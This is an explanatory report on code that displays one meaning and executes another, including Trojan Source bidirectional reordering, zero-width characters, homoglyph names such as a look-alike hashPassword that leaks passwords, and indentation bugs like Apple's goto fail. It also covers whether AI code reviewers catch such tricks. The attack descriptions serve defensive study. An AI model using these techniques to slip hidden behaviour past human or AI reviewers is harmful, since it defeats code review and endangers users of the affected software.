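# Can language model code reviewers catch code whose displayed meaning differs from its executed meaning?

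## What does it mean for code to show one thing and run another?

People write programs as source code, which a compiler translates into machine instructions or an interpreter runs directly. People also read source code on a screen to decide whether to trust it. Usually the program they read is the program that runs. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, released in 2021 and presented in final form in 2023) showed that tampering with the way a file encodes its text can make a program look harmless on screen but do something else when it runs. The paper demonstrates this in twelve programming languages, without changing any compiler.

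Language models now review a good deal of new code, and they receive it directly as text, not as a screen display. Whether that protects them from being misled depends on where the difference arises between what a person sees and what the machine runs.

### From stored bytes to the screen and to the parser

Take one line, in the style of C or JavaScript:

`if (isAdmin) unlock();`

The line above tells the computer to run a routine named `unlock` if the value named `isAdmin` is true. The file on disk stores this line as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Capital A, for example, is U+0041. An encoding determines which bytes represent each code point. According to the *Unicode Security Guide*, U+0041 becomes the single byte 41 in UTF-8,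 the most common encoding on the web, and the two bytes 41 00 in one form of UTF-16. In UTF-8, the line takes up 22 bytes, one for each character, including spaces. Any program that opens the file turns those bytes back into 22 code points in the order they are stored, which is called their logical order.

Up to this point the person's editor and the compiler do the same work. After it they have different jobs.

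To display code, the editor first processes control characters, which have no shape of their own but affect how the text around them appears. It also determines the order in which to display the text. English appears in logical order from left to right, but Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm sets the order when a line mixes them with English. A font then provides a glyph, the visible shape, for each character. Fonts often give different characters the same shape. For example, a Latin A, a Cyrillic А and a Greek Α are three code points that most readers could not tell apart.

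Most editors also colour the result, with comments (notes for human readers, which the computer skips) in one colour and commands in another. These colours are weaker evidence of how the computer will treat the text than they appear to be. In *Unicode Source Code Handling*, the Unicode standard for program text, Leroy and Davis (2024) point out that an editor typically colours code using its own rules for where each line ends, independently of the compiler's rules. When Boucher and Anderson tried their examples in common editors, whether the colouring looked odd depended on the editor and the attack.

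The compiler's parser reads the code points in logical order, groups them into the words and punctuation of the programming language, drops the comments and fits the rest to the language's grammar. For the sample line, the result is a small tree with a condition at the top and a call to `unlock` beneath it, and that tree determines everything the computer later does. Fonts, colours and display order have no effect. Boucher and Anderson explain in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, a summary of their work, that the machine uses the order in which the file stores the characters, whatever order the screen shows.

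Displaying text and parsing it follow different rules, so code can look different from what runs even when the editor and compiler both work correctly. Leroy and Davis give an example of a loop in the programming language Ada that seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. The file stores tav first and alef second, with no invisible characters. The display algorithm sets the Hebrew from right to left, which puts alef on the left, so a reader going through the rest of the line from left to right sees "alef to tav". The computer gets a range that starts at the end of the alphabet and ends at the beginning, which it treats as empty, so the loop runs zero times.

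Mismatches also arise by accident. In another of Leroy and Davis's cases, a programmer wants to name something `HTTPОтвет` ("HTTP response"), half in Latin letters and half in Cyrillic, but begins the Russian word on the English keyboard layout. The programmer notices the wrong letters, deletes them and switches layout, but leaves the O because a Latin O looks right. Every later use of the name, typed with a Cyrillic О, refers to something that does not exist. The compiler reports an error, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it."

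### Displayed and executed meaning

The displayed meaning of a piece of code is what a competent reader takes it to do from how it appears on screen. Its executed meaning is what it does when a compiler or interpreter processes its stored characters. Leroy and Davis describe the basic problem as two lines of code that differ in memory but look the same or confusingly similar. Someone who can create such a pair can show a reviewer the harmless line while the computer runs the other.

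An ordinary bug is visible in the displayed code. The programmer wrote something other than what they intended, but a careful enough reader can work out what it does. This holds even when someone plants the bug deliberately. Boucher and Anderson recall an attempt to plant a backdoor in the kernel of a Unix-type operating system by changing a double equals sign, which compares two values, to a single one, which overwrites the first value with the second. The change would have let an attacker take full control of a machine, but experienced developers caught it because it was visible in the code.

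Code that is merely hard to read is also a different problem, because readers know they have not understood it and can ask for a rewrite or refuse the change. When code's displayed meaning differs from its executed meaning, the danger is that readers wrongly believe they have understood it.

The line between this kind of code and other deceptive code is not perfectly sharp. Programmers have held competitions in "underhanded" code, which looks innocent but hides a flaw. Boucher and Anderson list misusing macros (shorthand that the compiler expands) and replacing numbers with letters among the usual techniques, and they allow that their own attacks could count as a form of underhanded code. A letter that passes for a digit already comes close to a gap between displayed and executed meaning. A workable test is whether the text's appearance or its logic misleads the reader.

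Published methods for deliberately making code appear to do one thing and run another fall into three families. The first, reordering and invisible characters, uses characters the reader cannot see to change the order in which a line is displayed or where a comment or quotation ends. The second, look-alike names, uses homoglyphs, which are characters with the same shape but different code points, such as Latin H and Cyrillic Н, so that two separate things in a program seem to share one name. The third is misleading indentation, where the layout makes a statement look like part of a block, such as the code that runs only if a condition holds, but the language's grammar puts it outside that block.

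When code shows one thing and runs another, the machine still processes the code as written. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* (Urban, 2022), a proposal to the body that standardises C++, makes this point about look-alike names, saying that they confuse reviewers and programmers but not compilers.

Unlike the other two families, misleading indentation needs no unusual characters. The Unicode Consortium's (2023) list of the main kinds of source code spoof covers line-break spoofs, confusable characters and bidirectional ordering. It does not include indentation, which needs only ordinary spaces. A character scan, meaning a fixed-rule program that reports listed or suspicious code points, will not flag such a file. A project could ban every character outside the English keyboard and remain exposed. However, all the evidence is visible on the screen, so a reader who ignores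 the layout and follows the brackets will get the right answer, which nobody can do with an invisible character.

### Why projects depend on review

Software teams guard against bad changes largely by having someone other than the author read them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) defines code review as peer review of changes to a codebase and related material such as tests and documentation. Besides finding defects, code review serves several other purposes, such as spreading knowledge through a team.

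In a typical code review, a contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. Reviewers read a diff, which marks the lines added and removed and typically leaves out most of the unchanged code. If a change calls a routine defined in an untouched file, the definition may not appear on the page. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the contributor revises, and somebody accepts or rejects the result. A forge, which is a site such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket, hosts both the code and this exchange, so many reviewers read code as a web page whose appearance depends on the forge and the browser.

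Anyone can read open-source code and strangers can contribute to it, so code review is partly a security measure. In the 2021 announcement that *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* quotes, Anderson wrote that operating systems and other critical software rely on people to read everything that volunteers submit and catch anything malicious. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a web security foundation, and Debian, a Linux distribution, require a human to review every pull request, partly for security reasons.

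Modern programs include packages that other people wrote, so a flaw in one popular package spreads to everything built on it. Boucher and Anderson assume an attacker who can only propose a change to the target or one of its packages, or post a code sample where a developer may copy it. They call human review the principal control against such an attacker. Review fails if the program the reviewer approves is not the one the project merges. Testing might still expose the difference, but an attacker can choose a change that the tests do not exercise.

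Human reviewers are also under more strain than they were in 2021. Constantin reported in October 2026 that software agents now start 40% of pull requests on GitHub (*GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests*). Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among the 322 who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift is probably a sensible use of limited attention, but it also means fewer people look closely at individual lines, where an odd character or a wrongly indented statement would appear.

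### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. Many are review agents, which can also use tools such as a shell, a search or a compiler. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) described the product at launch as a way to "offload basic reviews" to an agent that finds bugs and suggests fixes, either on request or automatically. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026), the current version also explores the repository beyond the diff, reads linked discussions and plans how to review long changes.

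According to the same post, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. It made no comment in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub counts in its favour, saying that "silence is better than noise." This is a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary bugs, but developers can infer little from the reviewer's silence about whether it examined a line's characters, or noticed anything odd and judged it too minor to mention.

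Those are a vendor's figures for its own product, but independent counts show the same growth. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub activity up to April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave. They identified 2.83 million pull requests written by coding agents, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had at least one review from an AI product. The count is a lower bound because it misses reviewers with no recognisable signature. Pull requests written by agents and reviewed by AI rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

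How often the AI is the only reviewer matters more for security. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents were the only recorded reviewers for 59% of the 12,975 that did have one, or more than 7,000 pull requests. Maintainers may have looked at some pull requests without leaving a comment, so these figures may overstate how often no person looked at the code.

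People remain more involved inside companies. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders sponsored by an AI review vendor. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, while 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. This manual review is often shallow, as 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

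A person reviewing code on a code-hosting site sees the text as the font and display algorithm render it. A language model reviewer ordinarily receives the characters themselves, in logical order, split into short units called tokens. This seems to give the model the same information as a compiler, with invisible characters included in the input and a Cyrillic Н distinct from a Latin H.

A language model may still be fooled even though it receives characters instead of pixels. The harness, the software that chooses what text the model receives, may alter or drop characters. If an odd character does reach the model, the model may still miss it, because most of the code it was trained on does what it appears to do. And misleading indentation reaches the model with the same deceptive layout that a person sees.

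## How do invisible characters change what code appears to say?

Reordering attacks exploit the Bidirectional Algorithm, which determines how to lay out text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts (Unicode Consortium, 2026). Hebrew and Arabic readers depend on it because numbers and English words run left to right even within their right-to-left scripts, so one sentence can change direction several times.

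### How the algorithm orders a line

The algorithm starts from the direction of each character. Latin and Cyrillic letters are strongly left-to-right, and Hebrew and Arabic letters are strongly right-to-left. Most digits have a weaker direction. Spaces and most punctuation have no direction of their own and generally take it from the surrounding text. The algorithm uses these types to give every character a level, a number for how deeply the text is nested. Even levels run left to right and odd levels right to left. The algorithm then reverses stretches of text, starting with the deepest, until each level runs in its assigned direction.

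The specification includes an example in which capitals stand for Hebrew or Arabic letters and small letters for English ones. The file stores:

`car is THE CAR in arabic`

The English words are at level 0. The capitals are at level 1, and so is the space between them, because it has right-to-left letters on both sides. The screen therefore shows:

`car is RAC EHT in arabic`

Someone who reads Arabic takes the middle part from right to left and gets "THE CAR".

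The automatic layout sometimes puts text in the wrong order. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) describes an end-of-line Hebrew comment that mentions two labels in Latin letters. The default layout scrambles it into the equivalent of ".HL4 section ,UAX9 display the text according to". A pair of invisible characters around the comment fixes the order. These are bidirectional control characters, and Unicode has four kinds.

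| Kind | Code points | Effect on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act like one invisible letter with a direction |
| Embeddings | U+202A, U+202B | Set a base direction for the text that follows, which still interacts with its surroundings |
| Overrides | U+202D, U+202E | Force all the characters that follow to run one way, whatever their own direction |
| Isolates | U+2066, U+2067, U+2068 | Set a base direction and lay out the text that follows as a sealed block |

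The character U+202C closes an embedding or override, and U+2069 closes an isolate. If the closing character is missing, the effect lasts until the end of the paragraph. Most code editors and terminals treat a new line as a new paragraph, according to Viktorin (2021) in *Unicode-related Security Considerations for Python*, so reordering is usually limited to a single line.

### From "a b c" to an anagram

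Boucher and Anderson introduce their attack with a schematic example. They place the letters "a b c" between the characters that open and close a right-to-left isolate, and the screen shows "c b a". The letters are best understood as stand-ins for blocks of text, because under the specification, real Latin letters inside a right-to-left isolate keep their left-to-right order unless an override reverses them.

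Nesting isolates allows more reordering. In their next example, a right-to-left isolate contains two left-to-right isolates, one holding "a b c" and the other "d e f". Each inner block keeps its own order, but the outer isolate arranges the blocks from right to left, so the screen shows "d e f a b c". With more layers, someone can move pieces of a line almost anywhere, making the displayed line an anagram of the stored one.

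The algorithm also mirrors paired symbols in right-to-left text, so that an opening bracket still opens towards the words it encloses. In code, this can change the apparent meaning of an operator. Leroy and Davis give an example in the programming language Rust, where invisible right-to-left marks around the operator make `<<` display as `>>`. The code appears to shift a number's binary digits eight places to the right, which would make the number smaller, but it actually shifts them to the left.

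### Why comments and strings matter

Most programming languages restrict where control characters can appear. A stray one between two commands usually causes a syntax error, so the program does not run.

Boucher and Anderson identified comments and string literals as two places where the compiler doesn't reject invisible characters. The compiler skips the contents of a comment. A string literal is text in quotation marks that the program handles as data, such as a message or a password, and it may contain almost any character.

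The parser uses certain symbols to detect where a comment or string ends, but the Bidirectional Algorithm gives those symbols no special meaning. A control character inside a comment can therefore change where text outside the comment appears on screen. Part of the comment may appear where code belongs, or code may appear to be part of the comment.

Random reordering would not help an attacker because the line would look like nonsense and a reviewer would ask about it. The displayed version must also be valid code and look like something a programmer would write. This limits the attacker because reordering cannot add visible characters, so the harmless line on the screen and the harmful line in the file must contain the same ones, apart from mirrored symbols. Comments and strings make this easier because they can hold text that matters in only one of the two versions.

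According to Boucher and Anderson, the characters also survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems. A posted code sample can therefore carry the attack.

### Three types of attack

Boucher and Anderson describe three general types, and do not present them as a complete list.

In an *early return*, an instruction that ends a function looks like part of a comment or string. One example is a Python program in which Alice has a bank balance of 100 and a function is supposed to subtract 50. On the screen, the function begins with a docstring, a quoted description of the function, that includes the word "return". The line that subtracts the money comes next, so a reader expects Alice to end up with 50. But Python runs the "return" as an instruction, so the function ends before the subtraction and Alice still has 100.

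She still has 100 because Python never reaches the subtraction, even though it is in the file where the reader sees it. In the stored text, the description ends before the word "return", so Python treats that word as an instruction to leave the function.

*Commenting-out* makes part of a comment look like code. In a C example, the screen shows a comment followed by a check that the user is an administrator. In the file, the check is part of the comment, so it never runs, and the program prints "You are an admin." whether or not the user is one. This may be the most worrying type for a reviewer, who would look for a security check, see one and move on.

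In a *stretched string*, text that appears to follow a string is inside it. A JavaScript example seems to compare a user's access level with the word "user" and end the line with a comment. The comment is part of the string, so an ordinary user's access level, "user", is compared with a longer string. The two do not match, so the program treats the user as an administrator.

### Results in twelve languages

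Boucher and Anderson's first release covered C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The 2023 paper added SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. For each language, they wrote a simple program that should print nothing as displayed but printed "You are an admin." when run.

The languages differ in how natural the displayed code can look. In Python and SQL, all three types can produce ordinary-looking code. In C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Bash, commenting-out and stretched strings look ordinary, but an early return needs oddly written comment markers. In C, for example, `*/` closes a comment but becomes `/*` when reversed, so an attentive reader might notice something wrong. Assembly and Solidity have a similar problem with stretched strings.

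These tests show that the compilers accepted the files and that the resulting programs misbehaved. The researchers wrote short programs specifically for the tests, so the results do not measure how often a reviewer would miss such a change in a real project. They do suggest that the weakness is general. Boucher and Anderson also got the same results when they replaced UTF-8 with a Chinese text standard and with an Israeli one.

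Only Solidity had any defence before Boucher and Anderson contacted the vendors. In December 2020, Solidity (2020) described a contest entry that used direction-changing characters in a comment to swap a day and a month unnoticed, so that a program upgrade would happen much earlier than expected. By the time of Boucher and Anderson's tests, the compiler rejected the direction-changing characters called embeddings and overrides but still accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack to work. Unicode added isolates later than the other two, in version 6.3, and a blocklist that omits them leaves attackers the most precise tool for reordering text.

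C# unexpectedly accepted bidirectional control characters in variable names and ignored them, so a name with a hidden character and the same name without it referred to the same variable. This weakness resembles the advice in Unicode versions 3.0 to 4.0.1, which, according to Leroy and Davis, recommended allowing formatting characters in names but ignoring them in comparisons. Unicode now disallows most formatting characters in names.

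### A disputed vulnerability

The attack has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists it as *CVE-2021-42574* and places the fault in the Bidirectional Algorithm, in versions of Unicode up to 14.0. The entry has also been labelled "disputed", and it includes an alternative account from the Unicode Consortium. The Consortium attributes the problem to the nature of international text and says that applications that display code need to deal with it. In both accounts, a reviewer can see code in a misleading order. The accounts differ on who is at fault, which affected how vendors later responded.

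Davis and colleagues, who work on the Unicode standard, argue that the controls have behaved this way since the standard's first version in 1991 and are "not in Unicode on a whim". They point out that text can be reordered without control characters, as in the Ada loop over the Hebrew alphabet. In one of their examples, a line of C++ seems to print a long piece of fixed text but prints the contents of a variable named `password`. Ordinary Hebrew letters in the line disguise where the fixed text ends.

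Viktorin gives a simpler example in Python. A line creates a string of 100 copies of one character and ends with a comment. If the character is a Latin X, the line displays correctly. If it is the Hebrew letter alef, a browser shows a string containing a single alef, and the "times 100" appears to be part of the comment. Python still creates 100 copies. Banning every bidirectional control character would therefore block the precise rearrangements in Boucher and Anderson's examples, but a project that allows Hebrew or Arabic in its code would still be somewhat exposed.

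Others questioned whether the attack was new. *On "Trojan Source" Attacks* (2021), a critical essay from the day of the release, links to earlier examples in Go from 2017, Rust from 2018, C++ from 2019 and Ruby from 2020. The essay is right that programmers had already found the basic trick, but Boucher and Anderson turned it into a general method and tested it across languages. In their announcement, they credit the idea to their earlier work on machine learning, in which they used direction overrides, look-alike letters and similar features to break systems that translate text or filter toxic content.

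### Characters with no width

Other invisible characters don't change the order of the text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise join. The zero-width space, U+200B, also has no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format code points by displaying them in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It counted 130 as invisible, after excluding those that showed a symbol or changed the layout, and warns that the result may differ in other programs.

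Two strings can both appear as "user" but compare as unequal because one contains a single zero-width space. This has the same effect as a stretched string, but without reordering any characters.

Boucher and Anderson also tried to hide invisible characters in function names. They reasoned that an attacker could define a second version of a common function, such as the one that prints text in C, under a name that looked identical. A call containing the hidden character would then run the attacker's version. The attack largely failed because nearly all the compilers they tested stopped with an error. The exceptions were Apple's clang compiler, which gave only a warning, and the SQL and shell-script tools. Most compiler teams had therefore already blocked invisible characters in names when the reordering attack appeared, but had left comments and strings unchecked.

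After the public disclosure, open-source contributors suggested a variant that does work. A multi-line comment ends with a two-symbol marker, and an invisible character between the symbols stops the compiler from recognising the marker. The reader sees a finished comment followed by code, but the compiler treats that code as part of the comment. In Boucher and Anderson's Rust example, the compiler ignores the whole body of a function, so the program prints nothing. Unlike reordering, this variant can affect many lines at once. It also uses no bidirectional control characters, so a scan for only those characters would miss it.

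Line endings can also make code look different from what runs. Unicode has several characters that can end a line, and editors and compilers do not all recognise the same ones. Leroy and Davis describe a C program that appears to have a comment on one line and, on the next, a check that stops the function if a value is missing. The character between them is U+2028, which the editor displays as a new line but the compiler does not treat as one, so the compiler reads the check as part of the comment and ignores it. The reverse can also happen. Viktorin warns that some editors do not display certain line endings that Python accepts, which makes a live command look like part of a comment.

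### What can give the trick away

Invisible characters often leave visible traces, as critics of Boucher and Anderson's original paper stressed. According to *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, any editor that colours comments differently from code exposes the paper's examples. Boucher and Anderson had less consistent results with colouring, and they expect that most developers would not notice an odd colour or investigate it far enough to understand it.

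Syntax colouring can also fail a reader who is paying attention. Davis and colleagues note that it can reveal a comment made to look like code, because the two have different colours, but it can't reveal that reordering has swapped two strings. Both strings have the same colour, so the swap leaves the colouring unchanged.

The cursor can also reveal a reordered line. It usually follows the stored order, so it jumps when someone moves along the line with the arrow keys or selects the text one character at a time. People rarely do this when they review a long change, and on a web page they would have to select the text to see the jump.

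The deception is easiest to notice in software that does not apply the Unicode bidirectional algorithm in the usual way. In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in widely used editors on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. IntelliJ showed the control characters on all three systems. Vim showed their code points on macOS and Ubuntu but garbled the line on Windows. Sublime Text did not reorder the text. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the deceptive version on every system.

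The code-hosting sites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab also displayed the misleading code in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, though Safari put the characters in the wrong order. All three sites have since changed how they display such characters. Before then, a developer could have seen the hidden characters in Vim on Ubuntu, but approved the same line on GitHub with no sign of them.

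## How do look-alike names and misleading indentation deceive a reader?

Boucher and Anderson also opened code containing a look-alike name in the same editors and code-hosting sites, and almost all of them made the false name look just like the real one. These included Sublime Text and IntelliJ, which had both revealed the reordered code, and GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket in every browser tested. The only exceptions were on Windows, where Eclipse had no glyph for the foreign letter and Vim displayed it wrongly.

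A homoglyph gives the reader fewer visible signs than reordering does, because every character on the line is visible and in its proper place. The cursor moves normally, and the name has the same colour as any other name. The reader simply mistakes one letter for another.

### Two names that look like one

Programmers give each function and variable a name, or identifier. When a program uses a name, the compiler looks for a matching definition, normally by comparing code points. Latin H (U+0048) and Cyrillic Н (U+041D) look alike but have different code points, so swapping one for the other changes a name as much as replacing H with J would.

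Boucher and Anderson demonstrated the look-alike name trick with two functions that both appear to be called `sayHello`. One name has a Latin H and the other a Cyrillic Н. In the C++ version, a reader expects a greeting, but the program prints "Goodbye, World!".

The demonstration worked in ten of the twelve languages studied, all except assembly and Solidity, and most of the tools reported no problem. In C and C++, the result depended on the compiler. Apple's clang built the program, but GNU's gcc and g++ stopped with "stray token" errors. These errors suggest that the GNU compilers did not accept the Cyrillic letter in any name, in which case an ordinary Russian name containing it would have failed too. The compilers were probably not checking for resemblance. The Rust compiler built the program but warned that the name contained "mixed script confusables" and suggested checking that the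 programmer meant to use it.

A reader of this short program can at least see that it seems to define the same function twice. Boucher and Anderson describe a more serious case, in which the second definition comes from an imported library. They imagine a function called `hashPassword`, which scrambles a password. Its look-alike first sends the unscrambled password over the network, then returns the same result as the original, so a test that checked only the result would pass.

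One letter in a minor variable's name can also cause a bug. Leroy and Davis give an example in C of a function that should fill a grid of numbers with zeros. One loop goes through the rows, and a loop inside it goes through the columns. On the screen, both loops count with a variable named `i`, which C allows, and the instruction that writes each zero seems to use the column counter. In the file, the column counter is a Cyrillic `і`, but the instruction contains a Latin `i`. The instruction therefore uses the row counter, and the function sets only the grid's diagonal to zero.

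The homoglyph attack has its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2021-42694. MITRE issued it on the same day in October 2021 as the entry for reordering, and filed both against the Unicode specification.

### An old trick from web addresses

Criminals were already using look-alike web addresses in July 2000, when, according to Boucher and Anderson, a campaign tried to collect PayPal passwords through paypaI.com, which has a capital i in place of the small L in "paypal". Both are ordinary English letters, so the trick did not need Unicode.

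Web addresses later allowed other alphabets, which added many more look-alikes. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) describes how two researchers registered a deceptive address in 2002 using the Russian letters that resemble C and O. For years the trick was mainly a demonstration, because few people used such addresses. But registrations of addresses with non-English characters grew from 2.0 million in 2009 to 7.5 million in December 2017. In May 2018, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that attackers had imitated its address.

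By then, Firefox and Chrome displayed many mixed-alphabet addresses in a coded form beginning with "xn--". Suzuki and colleagues point out that this code is hard for people to read and does not explain the danger. The coded form also did not help with look-alikes outside the Latin alphabet, such as the Chinese character 工 and the Japanese エ.

### How Unicode defines a look-alike

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a test for whether two pieces of text look alike. A program converts each one to a "skeleton", and if the skeletons match, the texts are "confusable". To make a skeleton, the program puts the characters in display order, separates accents from their letters and removes invisible characters. It then replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape. For example, Cyrillic с becomes Latin c, and œ becomes o followed by e.

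The test does not measure how closely characters resemble each other. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first and third also count as look-alikes, so the test can flag pairs that few readers would mix up. It can also miss pairs, because it relies on a hand-maintained list of similar shapes. Suzuki and colleagues compared images of characters in one font and found 13,208 look-alike pairs among the characters allowed in web addresses. Unicode's list at the time had 627 such pairs, and only 127 were in both. Part of the difference may come from the font, which lacked many of the allowed characters, but neither list was close to complete.

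The Consortium also classifies look-alikes by script, meaning a set of characters for writing, such as Latin or Cyrillic.

| Kind of look-alike | Example | Does the false name mix scripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | `paypal` and `paypaI`, with a capital i | No, it is all Latin |
| Mixed-script | `paypal` and `pаypаl`, with a Cyrillic а | Yes |
| Whole-script (a special case of mixed-script) | `scope` in Latin and `ѕсоре` in Cyrillic | No, it is all Cyrillic |

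A check for names that mix scripts would therefore flag the false `sayHello`, but not the PayPal address from 2000. It would also miss `іѕѕрасе` and `ехр`, which Leroy and Davis spell entirely in Cyrillic and which look like the names of two functions in C's standard library.

### What normalisation merges

Unicode often allows more than one way to store the same text. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such alternatives to one form, so a compiler can treat them as the same name.

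*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode defines. Canonically equivalent characters or sequences should always look and behave the same, like the two forms of é. Those with compatibility equivalence have the same abstract meaning but may look different, like an ordinary r and the mathematical letter 𝒓. NFC normalisation merges only canonical equivalents, while NFKC merges both kinds.

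Neither normalisation form merges Latin A, Greek Α and Cyrillic А, because Unicode treats them as different letters that share a shape. Normalisation therefore has no effect on the `sayHello` example. Merging such letters would damage ordinary text, since lowercase Latin H is h but lowercase Cyrillic Н is н.

Merging more characters can also create the opposite problem, where names that look different are the same. Leroy and Davis show a Python function that stores a vector, a quantity with a direction, in 𝒓 and its length in r. Python applies NFKC to names, so the two are one variable. The length overwrites the vector, and the function returns a single number, although it appears to return a vector. Leroy and Davis recommend NFC for case-sensitive languages, because programmers in those languages expect names that look different to be different.

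Adding normalisation to an existing language can change what old programs do. In another of Leroy and Davis's examples, a program has two counters with the same French name, but the file stores the é differently in each. One counts the lines in each document and the other counts the total. If the language starts to normalise names, the program always reports a total of zero.

### The cost of a ban

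A project could allow only English letters in names. This would keep the Cyrillic Н out of `sayHello`, but would also prevent people from naming things in their own languages. Readers could still confuse l with I, although fonts designed for code often make those letters distinct. Look-alikes could also remain in comments and strings. Leroy and Davis show a comment that seems to end, but its closing asterisk is a look-alike symbol, so the compiler treats the code after it as part of the comment.

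A milder rule would flag names that mix scripts, but harmless names often do, such as Leroy and Davis's example `HTTPЗапрос` ("HTTP request"), a natural name in a Russian web server. Highlighting every character that resembles an English letter would be worse, because such characters are common in ordinary Russian. Leroy and Davis call the resulting rate of false positives, or warnings about harmless code, "unacceptable" and expect that users would have to turn the warnings off. Those users are also the most likely to create look-alikes by accident, like the programmer mentioned earlier who left a Latin O in a Russian name.

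The Unicode Consortium warns that searching for whole-script look-alikes can also flag many legitimate words in both alphabets. For example, the English word "circle" has a Cyrillic look-alike.

Leroy and Davis propose a narrower rule, in which a tool would split each name at its capital letters and underscores, then flag only the pieces that mix scripts in a way the reader can't see. `HTTPЗапрос` would pass because each of its two pieces uses a single script. `Δt` would also pass, because neither letter has a look-alike in the other's alphabet. The tool would flag `Строкa`, a Russian word with a Latin a at the end.

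The all-Cyrillic `ехр` still passes this rule. A tool can find it only by comparing it with the other names in the program, as some compilers now do. The name it resembles may be far away in the same file, in another file or in a library, so a reviewer reading a diff may see only one of the two. Urban considers look-alike names impossible to detect without special tools, preferably the compiler itself.

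### When layout is not part of the grammar

Whether indentation can mislead depends on the programming language. Some languages make layout part of their grammar, while others ignore it.

In Python, the lines indented under a condition belong to it. Moving a line to the left takes it out of the block both on the screen and in the program, so a reader who trusts the indentation can tell which lines the condition controls.

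In C, Java and JavaScript, curly braces group the statements that belong to a condition. Without braces, the condition controls only the next statement, however the lines after it are indented. Programmers often omit the braces when a condition has just one statement. This is safe until someone adds a second statement below the first with the same indentation.

### Apple's "goto fail"

In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw of this kind in the code that iPhones, iPads and Macs used to make secure connections. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post published the day after the iPhone fix, analysed the faulty lines. With shorter names, and with comments in place of some parts, they looked like this:

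```
if ((err = add(serverRandom)) != 0)
    goto fail;
if ((err = add(signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = finish(hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;
/* check the server's signature */
fail:
    /* clean up */
    return err;
```

To check a signature from the server, the function first combines data from the connection into a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Each step stores its result in `err`, where 0 means success and any other number means an error. `goto fail` jumps to the label `fail` near the end, where the function cleans up and returns `err`.

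The first two lines add a random number from the server to the hash and jump to the end if that step fails. The next two do the same with the data the server signed. The fifth line is another `goto fail`, indented as if it also depended on the condition above. A reader who trusts the layout would see a harmless duplicate, because the first `goto fail` would already have jumped to the end if the step failed, and neither would run if it succeeded.

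But there are no braces, so the condition controls only the first `goto fail`. When the step succeeds, the computer skips that line and runs the second `goto fail`, which has no condition. It jumps past the end of the hashing and the signature check. `err` is still 0 from the step that succeeded, so the function reports that the signature is good even though it jumped to `fail`.

The missing check tied the connection to the right server. In the affected type of connection, the server sends its certificate, a public document that links its identity to a key, along with a temporary key for the session. It signs the temporary key with the certificate's matching private key, which only the real server should have. Without the check, anyone able to intercept the traffic could send a copy of the real certificate with their own temporary key. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2014-1266* (2014), an entry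 in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the attacker could sign with any private key or leave out the signature. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* warned that such an attacker could read or change the data, and described the fix as "restoring missing validation steps".

Ordinary use would not have revealed the flaw, since connections to honest servers worked as before. The flaw first shipped in September 2012 and lasted 17 months, according to *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014). Bland compared the library's source code before and after the fix and found that the only substantial change was removing the extra line.

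Some programmers argued that a rule requiring braces would have prevented the flaw. ImperialViolet questions this because code with braces can also be indented wrongly. The rule would probably still have helped here. Inside the braces, the duplicate line would have been harmless. After the closing brace, it would still have skipped the check, but the brace would have shown readers that the line was outside the block.

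People generally treat the flaw as an accident. ImperialViolet says, "I believe that it's just a mistake". Bland thinks a likely cause was a large merge, in which developers combine two versions of the code. The file contained six copies of the same sequence of steps, which made an unnoticed merge error more likely.

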